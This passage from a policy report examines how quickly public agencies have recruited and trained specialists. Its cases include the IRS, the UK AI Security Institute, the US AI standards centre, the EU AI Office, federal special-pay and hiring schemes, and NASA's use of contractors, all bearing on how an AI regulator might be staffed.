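| Arrivals for each person added | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Both groups took in about one newcomer for every two people who stayed, close to the consumer bureau's rate in fiscal 2013. The number of agents grew almost three times as fast because fewer of them left. So specialist headcount doesn't always grow more slowly, at least when an agency already has thousands of specialists and recruits from a large profession. An AI regulator would not have thousands of specialists to start with or a large profession to recruit from.

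Telephone work also takes a long time to master, despite its high turnover. The Taxpayer Advocate Service estimates that a representative needs two to three years of training and experience to give good service, about as long as a revenue agent's training. But a beginner can probably answer simple questions much sooner, while a beginner sent to audit a complicated partnership may only take up a colleague's time. How much newcomers can do in their first few months may matter more to an AI regulator than how long full training takes, because a one-year slowdown would end before either kind of recruit was fully trained.

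### Calls, audits and the part hiring played

Telephone service improved within about a year of the hiring surge. The Treasury reported that the IRS's "level of service" reached 87 per cent in the 2023 filing season, up from about 15 per cent a year earlier. The measure leaves out many callers, including some who hear only recorded information, so it overstates the chance of reaching a person. Calls also fell sharply as pandemic disruption eased, which may be why the IRS answered a larger share of them. Staff who answer telephones also deal with letters, and after the 2025 season GAO was still urging the agency to plan for its correspondence backlog.

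Audit results took longer to change. In fiscal 2024 the two divisions started about 53,000 audits of people with incomes above $400,000, up from an average of 29,000 a year over the previous five years. They had planned 70,000. But their total number of individual audits fell by about a third, so the increase came mainly from a change in whom they audited. Many of the new agents had worked there for only a few months. An audit of a very wealthy person takes two years on average, so most of the results of that year's hiring could not have appeared by January 2025.

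The amount of additional tax that examiners propose is an even less reliable sign of successful hiring. Accounting Today's *IRS enforcement efforts hit by cutbacks* reports that this amount rose from $12.9 billion in fiscal 2020 to $31.9 billion in 2023, while examination and collection staff fell from 18,472 to 17,475. A few very large cases can produce such a rise without any new staff. The agents hired in 2024 might have offered a better test once trained, but about 31 per cent of all revenue agents left in the first dismissals and resignations of 2025, according to TIGTA.

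## How government AI bodies have grown since 2023

The UK's AI Security Institute, the European Commission's AI Office and a US centre that has been renamed twice have each been recruiting people to oversee frontier AI models for at least two years. Unlike the tax service, they could not draw on a large existing profession. The UK institute appears to have added technical staff fastest, although it has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests. The EU office can fine those companies, but it had only 71 people in the two units most involved when its powers took effect.

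### Staff and budgets

The earliest UK counts come from two progress reports, one by the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the institute's predecessor, and one by its chair, Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, gives later UK counts and an early count for the EU office. The EU total for June 2026 comes from a parliamentary answer reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

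For the United States, FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* lists three years of appropriations, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares CAISI with the UK institute. The latest UK funding figure is from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Body | Date | Total staff | Technical staff | Budget |
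|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | June 2023 | – | 1 | £100m to start |
| UK | February 2024 | – | 23 | – |
| UK | August 2025 | about 250 | about 90 | – |
| UK | Mid-2026 | – | – | £60m–£65m a year (estimate) |
| UK | October 2026 | – | – | Extra £120m announced |
| US | Fiscal 2024 and 2025 | – | – | $10m a year |
| US | Mid-2026 | 80 or fewer (estimate) | – | $10m, plus about $5m from a loan |
| US | November 2026 | – | – | $10m a year |
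| EU | Autumn 2025 | over 125 | – | €46.5m |
| EU | June 2026 | over 140 | Most of the 40-plus in the safety unit | – |

The two estimates come from press comparisons. Transformer reported that the UK institute's funding in mid-2026 was almost six times the US centre's $15 million, or nearly $90 million. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK budget, or about $80 million. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer included half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spending over two years. Transformer also reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the US centre. If the UK institute still had about 250, the centre had roughly 80 or fewer.

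Few of these counts can be used to calculate a growth rate. The two EU totals cover the same workforce and imply growth of about 12 per cent in nine months, or 16 per cent a year. Both totals are minimums, so the rate is approximate. The US centre has no two comparable staff counts, but its annual appropriation hasn't risen in three years.

In the UK, the institute went from 23 "technical researchers" to about 90 "technical staff" in 18 months. If both counts cover the same jobs, the number grew by about 150 per cent a year. The true rate is lower if the second count includes engineers whom the first left out. The institute gained an average of nearly four people a month. At a steady pace, it would have passed 30 around spring 2024 and 100 around late 2025.

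If a tenth of the institute's technical staff left each year, it hired about 1.8 people a year for each one who stayed. That is roughly three times the rate at the consumer bureau or the tax service. The institute's small starting size explains part of the difference, but its recruits probably also needed less training.

### How a UK taskforce became an institute

The UK government announced the taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million in funding, according to Computer Weekly. When Ian Hogarth became chair in June, its parent department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join.

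Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience at the frontier of AI. The total rose from 3 in June to more than 50 after 11 weeks. It reached 150 by the end of October, according to a second report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), and 168 in January 2024. The 23 researchers then had an average of about seven years each, which suggests that they needed little technical training.

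The measure is a poor guide to capacity, though, because one person with ten years' experience counts as much as ten people with one year each. The total also probably includes part-time staff, since Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford.

Hogarth wrote that the taskforce couldn't match companies' pay but could compete on its mission. Unlike most public employers, it could also offer early access to AI models, which several large AI companies had promised it in June 2023. Well-known recruits helped attract others. In July 2023 a candidate said Hogarth might never recruit someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined in February 2024, and Hogarth used his name to advertise for more researchers.

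The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's private office and had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team, so its scientists didn't have to learn government procedure alone. Several outside organisations supplied evaluators, and two people joined on secondment. The taskforce avoided some of the difficulties Stinchcombe described because its managers already had relationships across government and its partners already had working tests.

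The institute could do useful work while it was still small. In autumn 2023 the taskforce prepared ten-minute demonstrations of AI risks for the first international AI Safety Summit. By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and more than 20 partner organisations, and had begun testing companies' models before release. It checked whether the models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and also looked for effects on society, dangerous autonomy and weak safeguards. It published its first test results in May, covering models already available to the public, according to the AI Security Institute.

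By the end of 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its director's *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). It had also run a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, and released testing software that other governments and companies use. These are the institute's own claims, but Transformer found some outside support for them in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for their mid-2026 models, which list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that the US centre found.

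Another UK government AI team grew much more slowly. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds tools for public services, started with 30 employees in November 2023 and had 43 the following September, against a target of 70 (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*). Both teams were recruiting AI specialists for the UK government, so location can't explain the difference. The safety institute's mission and access to unreleased models may have made it more attractive to recruits.

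Several people who built the AI Security Institute have since left or changed roles. In November 2026 its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, described Irving and Gal as former staff. Jade Leung, who joined from OpenAI in 2023 and became chief technology officer, gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay on as vice-chair.

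The directors have changed too. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025. Henry de Zoete held the post a year later, and by November 2026 he and Nate Burnikell were both directors, as their signatures on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) show. An institute with 90 technical staff can cope with such changes more easily than one with 23, but new leaders still need time to learn the job.

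In July 2026 the government disbanded the institute's parent department and began combining its work with business and trade. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported. In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee wrote to de Zoete to complain that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The delay may be due to the reorganisation, a shortage of senior staff or poor administration.

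### Three leaders in four months at the US centre

The US centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In April 2024 the Commerce Secretary appointed five senior staff (Cooper, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*, 2024). One was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined the UK taskforce's advisory board the year before. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

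The centre received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. If an employee costs $200,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 50 people and leaves nothing for computing. The $200,000 is an assumption, but at any plausible cost per employee the centre can't grow much without more money.

Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored a bill to write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million, and a broader draft bill he prepared with Representative Lori Trahan would authorise that amount.

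Accounts differ on why the smaller bill stayed at $20 million. FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources said a House rule capped the amount and stopped such amendments before they could be formally introduced. Both may be true, since Obernolte could have proposed the higher figure knowing it couldn't pass. Even if the bill became law, it would only authorise the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

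The centre also lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he started. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over about a week later and resigned in July after three months. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

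Burns's removal may have a lasting effect on recruitment. Most people with experience of frontier models have worked for a handful of companies, so a centre that rejects candidates for having worked at one of them shrinks an already small pool. Other candidates may hesitate to leave a well-paid job if politicians could dismiss them within days. No survey has measured this effect, but the Associated Press reported that people had left the centre.

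The administration has also made the centre's work less visible. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed details of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports.

In October, CNA, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the planned move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By 8 November, the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, two former officials told Associated Press. These accounts don't establish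 that a formal transfer had taken place.

Supporters of the move think working closer to the President could give the centre more influence and money. Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress its findings to please technology companies. If the three senior people being moved stop running their old teams, there could also be fewer experienced managers to train new staff.

### Four counts of the EU office

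The published EU figures differ mostly because they count different groups. The totals of 125 and 140 cover the whole AI Office at different dates. More than 40 of the 140 work in its AI safety unit, which examines the most advanced models. In July 2026 this unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people combined, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The compliance unit therefore had about 30. The other half of the office presumably handles its remaining duties, such as encouraging AI development in Europe.

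The "about 40" posts planned for 2027 are additional positions in those two units. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists posts for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technology specialists. If the office fills all 40 and nobody leaves, the two units will grow from 71 to 111, or by 56 per cent. If a tenth of the present staff leave, growth will be about 46 per cent. The units would take in about 0.6 newcomers for each person who stayed, close to the consumer bureau's rate a year after it opened.

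The office may not meet the target. In autumn 2025 it planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. By June 2026 it had grown by only about 15 people, though it may have hired more and lost some of them. Transformer found that at least two of its staff had moved to the UK institute in 2025, and that one of the safety unit's early recruits had come from the UK institute.

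Senior appointments were especially slow. The office launched in 2024 but still had no head of its safety unit in autumn 2025. Applications for its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty nine months later. By July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. If this is the same post, the Commission took between nine and 19 months to fill it after applications closed.

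The pool of candidates was small. Recruits must be EU citizens, and officials face informal pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a policy researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that many leading European AI experts had moved to the United States or preferred to live in cities such as London and Paris. Applicants could wait several months, and some took other jobs in the meantime.

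The new posts come with one-year contracts that can be extended to a total of six years. Applicants need two EU languages and must pass a general selection test before the Commission can recruit them. The call for jobs starting across 2027 closed on 8 September 2026, so an applicant might wait about four to 15 months to start. The Commission can cancel the recruitment if the 2027 budget doesn't provide enough money.

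A one-year contract may suit someone on leave from a university, but it is hard to recommend to an engineer with a permanent job. The office also gains little unless it extends the contract, because a new specialist may need most of the first year to learn the job.

### Why the three grew at different speeds

The UK body started with the most money. Its initial £100 million was more than twice the EU office's €46.5 million at Transformer's exchange rates, and 13 times the US centre's annual appropriation. These amounts cover different periods, so they don't show how yearly spending compared. But the UK taskforce knew from the start that it could hire a large team and buy computing time.

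The UK could also choose from more people, because it can sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. Posts that need security clearance, however, usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK. The UK also adds an allowance to the salaries of technical staff, while EU pay scales are rigid. Kratsios told Congress that recruits to the US centre could easily earn more in the private sector, and proposed hiring talented people for limited "tours of duty".

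Hogarth told Transformer that the government set up the institute to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy, but he stressed in his first progress report that the taskforce followed the same Treasury spending controls and conflict-of-interest rules as the rest of its department. The taskforce's advantage seems to have been in hiring and political access rather than a general exemption from the rules.

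The UK and US institutes differed just as much in their political support. Hogarth reported directly to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak as well as to the science minister. The UK institute kept its support when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, and Leung became Prime Minister Keir Starmer's AI adviser. In November 2026 Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, asked the institute to publish a letter about the growing risks of AI and offered other countries the institute's help, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The US institute depended on a president whose successor distrusted some of the people it would naturally have recruited.

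The EU office had the strongest legal mandate of the three and still grew slowly. Such a mandate can protect an agency from sudden closure, but it doesn't raise its salaries or loosen its citizenship rules. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of money, pay, citizenship rules and sponsorship. The UK had an advantage in all four, so its growth is a favourable example for a regulator rather than a typical one.

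### Testing bodies and regulators

The UK institute and the US centre test models mainly through voluntary agreements with companies. They can warn a company or a minister about a danger, but they can't block a release or impose a fine. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the UK institute would gain binding regulatory functions. The minister described its role as research into serious emerging risks (Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*).

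The EU office has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and documents, obtain access to models where necessary, order corrective action and impose fines. Most breaches of the EU's AI Act carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, rising to €35 million or 7 per cent for banned practices.

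The rules for these models had applied for a year before the office could enforce them, so, like the consumer bureau, it had time to prepare. But it grew little during that year. The office enforces only part of the act. National authorities oversee most other AI systems, and a separate supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

An agency that enforces rules needs different staff from one that only tests models. A testing body can choose which models to examine and publish a tentative result, while a regulator must collect evidence, meet deadlines, hear the company's side and defend its decision in court. This is why the EU's 2027 recruitment includes paralegals to manage case files. Because the work differs, the UK's 250 staff and the EU's 71 aren't directly comparable.

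A capable testing body can also have little effect on decisions. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The US centre seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline. But Transformer reported that the centre's evaluations had little influence and that presidential advisers and business leaders mattered more, so doubling the centre's staff would not have changed who made the decision.

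The UK's voluntary approach has similar limits. According to Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out in May 2026 that the institute's testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether the approach needed review. The institute concentrates on security risks, so the case is weak evidence of the quality of its tests. But if an evaluator finds a serious fault, it still depends on the company or another part of government to act.

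### Whether they are large enough

Critics think the EU office is far too small for its duties, which number well over 100. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 staff in the compliance and safety units alone. Even with all 40 new posts filled, those units would have just over half that many. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, also said the office needed more people to meet its legal deadlines.

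Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was more positive when a member of parliament asked whether the EU had enough technical capacity. She said most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency provided support. A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the office. Outside advisers can help it judge a difficult test, but its own staff still have to investigate and decide on penalties.

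People disagree less about the US centre. Kratsios agreed that it could benefit from more resources, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought $20 million would let it do slightly more of its present work, and do it a little better. Its defenders emphasise quality over size, and Transformer described its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

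Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn questioned, in comments to the Associated Press, what role government testing was supposed to play, since the White House has encouraged companies to set up their own evaluations or hire outside evaluators. The centre's proper size depends on that role, because checking a sample of companies' results would take fewer people than testing every frontier model independently.

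The UK institute has the strongest case for being large enough for its present role, since it has tested many models while still having time for research. In *Budget Bytes*, the industry group techUK welcomed the extra £120 million and called the institute one of Britain's most credible contributions to international AI. Spread evenly over three years, the money would add £40 million a year, or roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the institute's estimated budget. In late November, however, the institute's careers page listed no open technical roles, so the money had not yet led to a visible round of specialist hiring.

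Others doubt that this growth will be enough. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Wallich, a training specialist who had helped develop a course at the institute for more than 400 civil servants, argued that public safety teams don't grow as fast as private AI research. The institute had 250 staff in August 2025, less than 5 per cent of Anthropic's headcount a year later. It needs enough evaluators to finish testing one model before the next arrives, though it doesn't need to match the headcount of a company that also builds and sells products.

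## Special pay and talent programmes

The UK's AI Security Institute recruited researchers for a fraction of what AI laboratories pay. Other public bodies have used separate pay scales, fixed terms and faster hiring rules to try to compete for specialists. These programmes have usually attracted many applicants, but most have hired far fewer people than planned.

### What comparable jobs pay

The UK's AISI advertised research scientist posts at £105,000 to £115,000 at one grade and £125,000 to £135,000 at the next. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* lists a more senior post at £145,000. About half of each total is an allowance for technical skills, paid on top of an ordinary civil service salary.

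In the United States, the General Schedule sets pay for most white-collar federal staff and caps it at $197,200 in 2026. The Tech Force, a recent scheme to recruit engineers, advertised salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump is recruiting tech personnel for government Tech Force* (2025). The European Commission is hiring technology specialists for its AI Office as contract staff in the highest group, where basic pay is very roughly €50,000 to €100,000 a year.

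| Employer | Yearly amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, senior technical grades | £105,000–£145,000 | Base salary and technical allowance, but not the employer's pension contribution |
| EU AI Office, technology specialists | about €50,000–€100,000 | Basic pay before EU tax, without allowances for family or moving abroad |
| US General Schedule, grades 13 to 15 in Washington | about $122,000–$197,200 | Salary with the local supplement, but not bonuses or benefits |
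| Anthropic, average for all staff | about $1.4 million | Salaries, benefits and the accounting value of shares |

The Anthropic figure is the latest quarter's personnel costs, annualised and divided by an outside estimate of about 4,700 staff. Excluding stock, it is about $500,000 per person, still more than twice the US cap. The UK institute's top package is roughly $195,000, close to the US cap, so a higher maximum salary probably doesn't explain why the institute grew faster than the US centre.

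### Separate pay scales

Congress exempted the main US bank regulators from the General Schedule in 1989 and told them to keep their pay comparable with one another. It later gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a similar arrangement, but the bureau still fell behind its hiring plans.

Higher pay may not be enough to fill an agency's posts. Around 2000, lawyers, accountants and examiners were leaving the Securities and Exchange Commission at about twice the rate of comparable federal staff. Congress let the commission pay more in 2002, but it then had trouble filling new posts after the Enron scandal. In 2003 Congress also exempted its accountants, economists and examiners from competitive hiring.

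DHS tried to change pay and selection together. In 2014 Congress let it create a separate system for cybersecurity staff, later named the Cybersecurity Talent Management System. The system bases pay on skills and market rates, tests applicants' abilities and keeps a pool of people who have passed. DHS took seven years to design it and opened it in November 2021.

The first recruit started about six months later, when the department was aiming for 150 selections by the end of September (Government Executive, 2022). In mid-August, four people had started and 17 more had accepted jobs and were going through background checks (Nextgov, *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent is slow*, 2022). Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023) gives a first-year total of 21 hires, which therefore probably includes people who hadn't yet started work.

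Hysen (2024), the department's chief information officer, told Congress in *Finding 500,000* that the system had attracted nearly 25,000 applications by May 2024. DHS had made over 345 offers and brought in 189 people. It had more than 1,000 assessed applicants waiting in the pool and nearly 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies. Some of those applicants may have had the wrong skills for the vacancies, but a simple shortage of candidates can't explain such slow hiring. Hysen acknowledged that the system had missed its targets and that security vetting sometimes determined how fast DHS could hire.

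DHS had hired faster without the new system. In 2021 it hired nearly 300 cybersecurity staff in a 60-day drive with a goal of 200, according to Security Magazine. Many of them had probably applied before the drive began, so the comparison makes hiring under the older rules look faster than it was. Still, a regulator that must be ready within a year can't spend seven years designing its own pay system. The legislature could instead use the founding law to give it an existing one, such as the system financial regulators use.

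### Fixed terms and hiring drives

The US Digital Service, founded in 2014 after the failed launch of the government's health insurance website, recruits technologists for two-year terms, which it can usually renew for another two years (Federal News Network, *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers*, 2026). The service recruited hundreds of people in its first decade, or at most several dozen a year on average. It is now called the US DOGE Service, and the Tech Force follows its model.

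The federal AI hiring surge began with President Biden's executive order of October 2023. By April 2024, agencies expected to make 750 hires by September 2025, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). These included "AI-enabling" staff as well as people who would build or test AI systems. The White House reported more than 250 hires by October 2024, about a third of the expected total with 11 months left. Many of the new staff were still on probation when the mass dismissals began in February 2025.

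DHS's contribution to the surge was an AI Corps of 50 people. The Corps received over 6,000 applications in about four months, and by June 2024 seven recruits had started and 19 were completing the paperwork and checks. The table compares these programmes' results with their targets. The later total for the cybersecurity system comes from the department's inspector general, as reported in FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*.

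| Programme | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DHS cybersecurity system, first fiscal year | 150 selections | 21 hires |
| DHS cybersecurity system, since 2021 | 2,000 hires | Several hundred |
| DHS AI Corps | 50 staff | 7 started by June 2024 |
| Federal AI hiring surge | 750 hires by September 2025 | More than 250 by October 2024 |
| US Tech Force | About 1,000 in the first group | About 500 by November 2026 |

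In November 2026 the White House said the Tech Force had hired nearly 500 private-sector engineers to secure government systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, which runs the programme, said that month that about 500 engineers had started work at agencies, FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports. The White House number appears to be right, though Kupor's count isn't an independent check.

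The work is broader than the White House's description suggests. Kupor told Fox Business that the engineers would join departments such as the Treasury to modernise their technology (Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*). In April 2026, OPM's lists of approved candidates had 353 names for software engineering, 201 for data science and 163 in a third group that included product managers. FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reported that a cybersecurity list was still to come. Most recruits are early in their careers. An AI regulator could use them to build its software, but few are likely to be ready to evaluate a frontier model.

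Kupor expected to make the first offers within 30 to 45 days of the launch in December 2025. About ten people had started by May and 60 by June, and then roughly 90 a month joined until mid-November. This is fast for specialist recruitment, but the recruits are spread across many agencies, so each agency trains only some of them. A new regulator would have to train them all.

### Who judges the candidates

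When personnel staff don't know a field, they tend to select for what they can check, such as job titles, years of service and words copied from the advertisement. An applicant who has tested dangerous capabilities in AI models may describe the work in terms the personnel office doesn't recognise, while a weaker applicant may match the advertisement exactly. For this reason, managers at the Internal Revenue Service sent back lists of candidates for technical posts.

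In 2019, OPM and the US Digital Service began testing an alternative in which subject experts help define the skills a post needs, read the résumés and interview applicants to decide who is qualified. Personnel staff still check citizenship and apply legal preferences, and the hiring manager chooses from the people who pass. Several agencies can then hire from the same list without repeating the assessment.

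Criteria set by experts help little if someone else removes most of the applicants first. FedRAMP, the office that approves cloud computing services for federal use, planned to hire 15 people for two-year terms. Its director, Pete Waterman, wrote that his team had defined the experience it needed but that personnel staff then reviewed only veterans' applications (FedScoop's *FedRAMP director put on admin leave after veterans’ hiring preference comments*). Federal law gives qualified veterans priority in hiring.

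Waterman's agency rejected his criticism and put him on leave for several weeks. His account is only one side of the dispute. One of the eligible applicants did receive an offer, so the preference hadn't removed everyone suitable, but FedRAMP couldn't find out whether better-qualified people had applied. A legislature that wants to keep the preference could let experts decide who is qualified before personnel staff apply the preference.

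### What higher pay achieves

Higher pay should help most with people who already want the job but can't afford to take it. The UK institute's allowance roughly doubles a researcher's salary, which could matter to someone with a London mortgage even though a laboratory would pay far more. None of the programmes has published acceptance rates at different salaries, so the size of this effect is unknown. The DHS figures don't give an acceptance rate either, because at least 156 people had offers but hadn't started, and some of them were still going through checks.

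Recruiters mostly emphasise attractions other than pay. Ian Hogarth promoted the UK taskforce's mission and its early access to models. Hysen said DHS offered technologists a chance to make a real difference. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service Accepts First Employee Amid Hiring Challenges* reports that Waterman told potential recruits, "I can't offer you more money", and instead promoted the experience of working at FedRAMP. These accounts are plausible but one-sided, since recruiters hear mainly from interested people, and specialists who never applied may care more about money.

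Hysen also reported that the DHS system's two-year retention rate was 94 per cent, compared with an average of 80 per cent in the technology industry. However, only a handful of its employees could have served two years by then, because just four had started by August 2022. The figure is probably the share of all recruits who were still there. Most had joined much more recently, so it is weak evidence that higher pay made people stay.

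Special pay can also move a shortage from one agency to another. In 2022 OPM's director, Kiran Ahuja, said federal personnel chiefs were worried about losing cybersecurity staff to agencies that paid more, and that DHS put others at a disadvantage. Federal News Network reported that FEMA, the disaster agency within DHS, began looking for ways to raise the pay of its existing cybersecurity staff. This suggests that managers feared losing experienced people if newcomers earned more.

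Another DHS agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), spent more than $138 million between 2020 and 2024 on bonuses to keep its specialists. Auditors found that CISA had kept no proper records of who received them (The Record's *DHS inspector general*) and that 240 recipients didn't work in cybersecurity (FedScoop's *DHS watchdog finds mismanagement in critical cyber talent program*). By December 2025, when the administration was ending the bonus scheme, it covered nearly half the agency's staff (Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency*, 2025).

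Cybersecurity Dive reported that staff defended the bonus as vital for keeping experts and said the audit lacked context. The auditors found $1.4 million in payments to people who weren't entitled to them, about 1 per cent of the total, but may have missed more because records were poor. A regulator could reduce the risk of such payments by tying extra pay to specific posts and having outside experts review the list of posts each year. It would then have to explain to its lawyers and inspectors why evaluators earned more than they did.

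### Losing people after the offer

Some specialists might accept a public salary but take another job while waiting for a hiring decision, as some applicants to the EU AI Office did. Conflict-of-interest rules can also deter people who hold shares in an AI lab. Quicker decisions or different rules could do more than a pay rise to recruit these specialists.

Security vetting can cancel part of the benefit of higher pay. The UK AI Security Institute's £145,000 post required candidates to be willing to undergo Developed Vetting, the UK's most thorough routine check. The institute says this usually requires at least ten years' UK residence, and sponsoring a foreign researcher's visa doesn't remove the requirement. So one of its best-paid posts was probably open to fewer of the world's specialists than many of its less senior ones.

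Recruits can face long waits even when an agency has permission to hire quickly. CISA has waived its usual hiring limits to rebuild its workforce, but about 250 prospective recruits were waiting for clearance in September 2026. How many will give up isn't known. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that bringing Tech Force recruits into the department took a long time even after the programme had found them.

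Managers can be an obstacle too. A federal scheme that let cybersecurity staff work temporarily at other agencies had advertised at least 106 positions and received 634 applications by May 2026, but only eight people were approved, HSToday reported. OPM has effectively suspended the scheme because of low participation. An agency that lends an expert loses that person's work, so its managers have good reason to refuse.

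### The time left for training

Special pay, expert assessment and shared lists can bring in more suitable applicants and speed up selection. They do much less to increase *k*, the number of newcomers each experienced person can train in a year. Suppose a regulator receives 600 applications for 20 posts. If an expert spends 20 minutes on each résumé and two experts spend an hour interviewing each of the best 60 applicants, selection takes 320 hours of expert time. If each of the 20 recruits then needs a quarter of a trained person's time for a year, teaching them takes about 9,000 hours, so even software that did all the selection would free only a small fraction of the time needed for teaching.

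Better selection can reduce the teaching recruits need if the people chosen have done similar work before. This seems to have helped the UK institute. But over half the staff in the DHS system were in entry-level or developmental jobs, and the Tech Force also recruits mainly early-career staff. These recruits still need a lot of teaching from experienced colleagues.

Higher pay can raise the growth limit by keeping the staff who train newcomers. If a bonus cut yearly departures among trained staff from 20 to 10 per cent, and every two remaining staff trained one newcomer a year, growth would rise from 20 to 35 per cent a year. A regulator with a small budget for special pay might therefore gain more by spending it on keeping its best trainers than on signing bonuses for newcomers.

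Fixed terms have the opposite effect after the first few years. If everyone leaves after two years and equal numbers join each year, half the staff leave every year, so each remaining person must train one newcomer to keep the agency the same size. With four-year terms, a quarter leave each year, and there are three remaining people to train each newcomer. Two-year terms could suit a one-year slowdown, since nobody's term would end during it. A permanent regulator would need to renew many of the terms or offer its best recruits permanent jobs before their terms ran out.

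## Contractors, national laboratories and borrowed staff

An agency that can't train recruits fast enough can pay other organisations to do some of its work, or borrow their staff for a fixed time. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) used contractors on a far larger scale than any of the agencies described so far. It met its deadline, landing people on the Moon in July 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. But NASA started with thousands of people who knew the technology, and an AI regulator would have only a few.

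### NASA's engineers and contractors

NASA opened in October 1958 with nearly 8,000 employees, who came from four laboratories of an older aviation research agency. It soon took over the Navy team behind the Vanguard satellite, and in 1960 it added more than 4,000 Army staff who built rockets under Wernher von Braun. It also gained the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology ran under contract.

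*Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (Levine, 1982) provides most of the later counts below, and *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* provides the 1960 figures and the 1965 contractor total. Support contractors provided services such as running test sites and writing computer programs. The last column also includes the people who built the rockets and spacecraft.

| Date | Civil servants | Support contractors | All contractor staff |
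|---|---|---|---|
| October 1958 | nearly 8,000 | – | – |
| 1960 | 10,000 | – | 36,500 |
| June 1962 | 23,511 | 3,525 | – |
| June 1963 | 29,488 | 6,758 | – |
| June 1964 | 31,957 | 10,200 | – |
| June 1965 | 34,049 | – | 376,700 |
| June 1966 | 35,708 | 26,962 | – |
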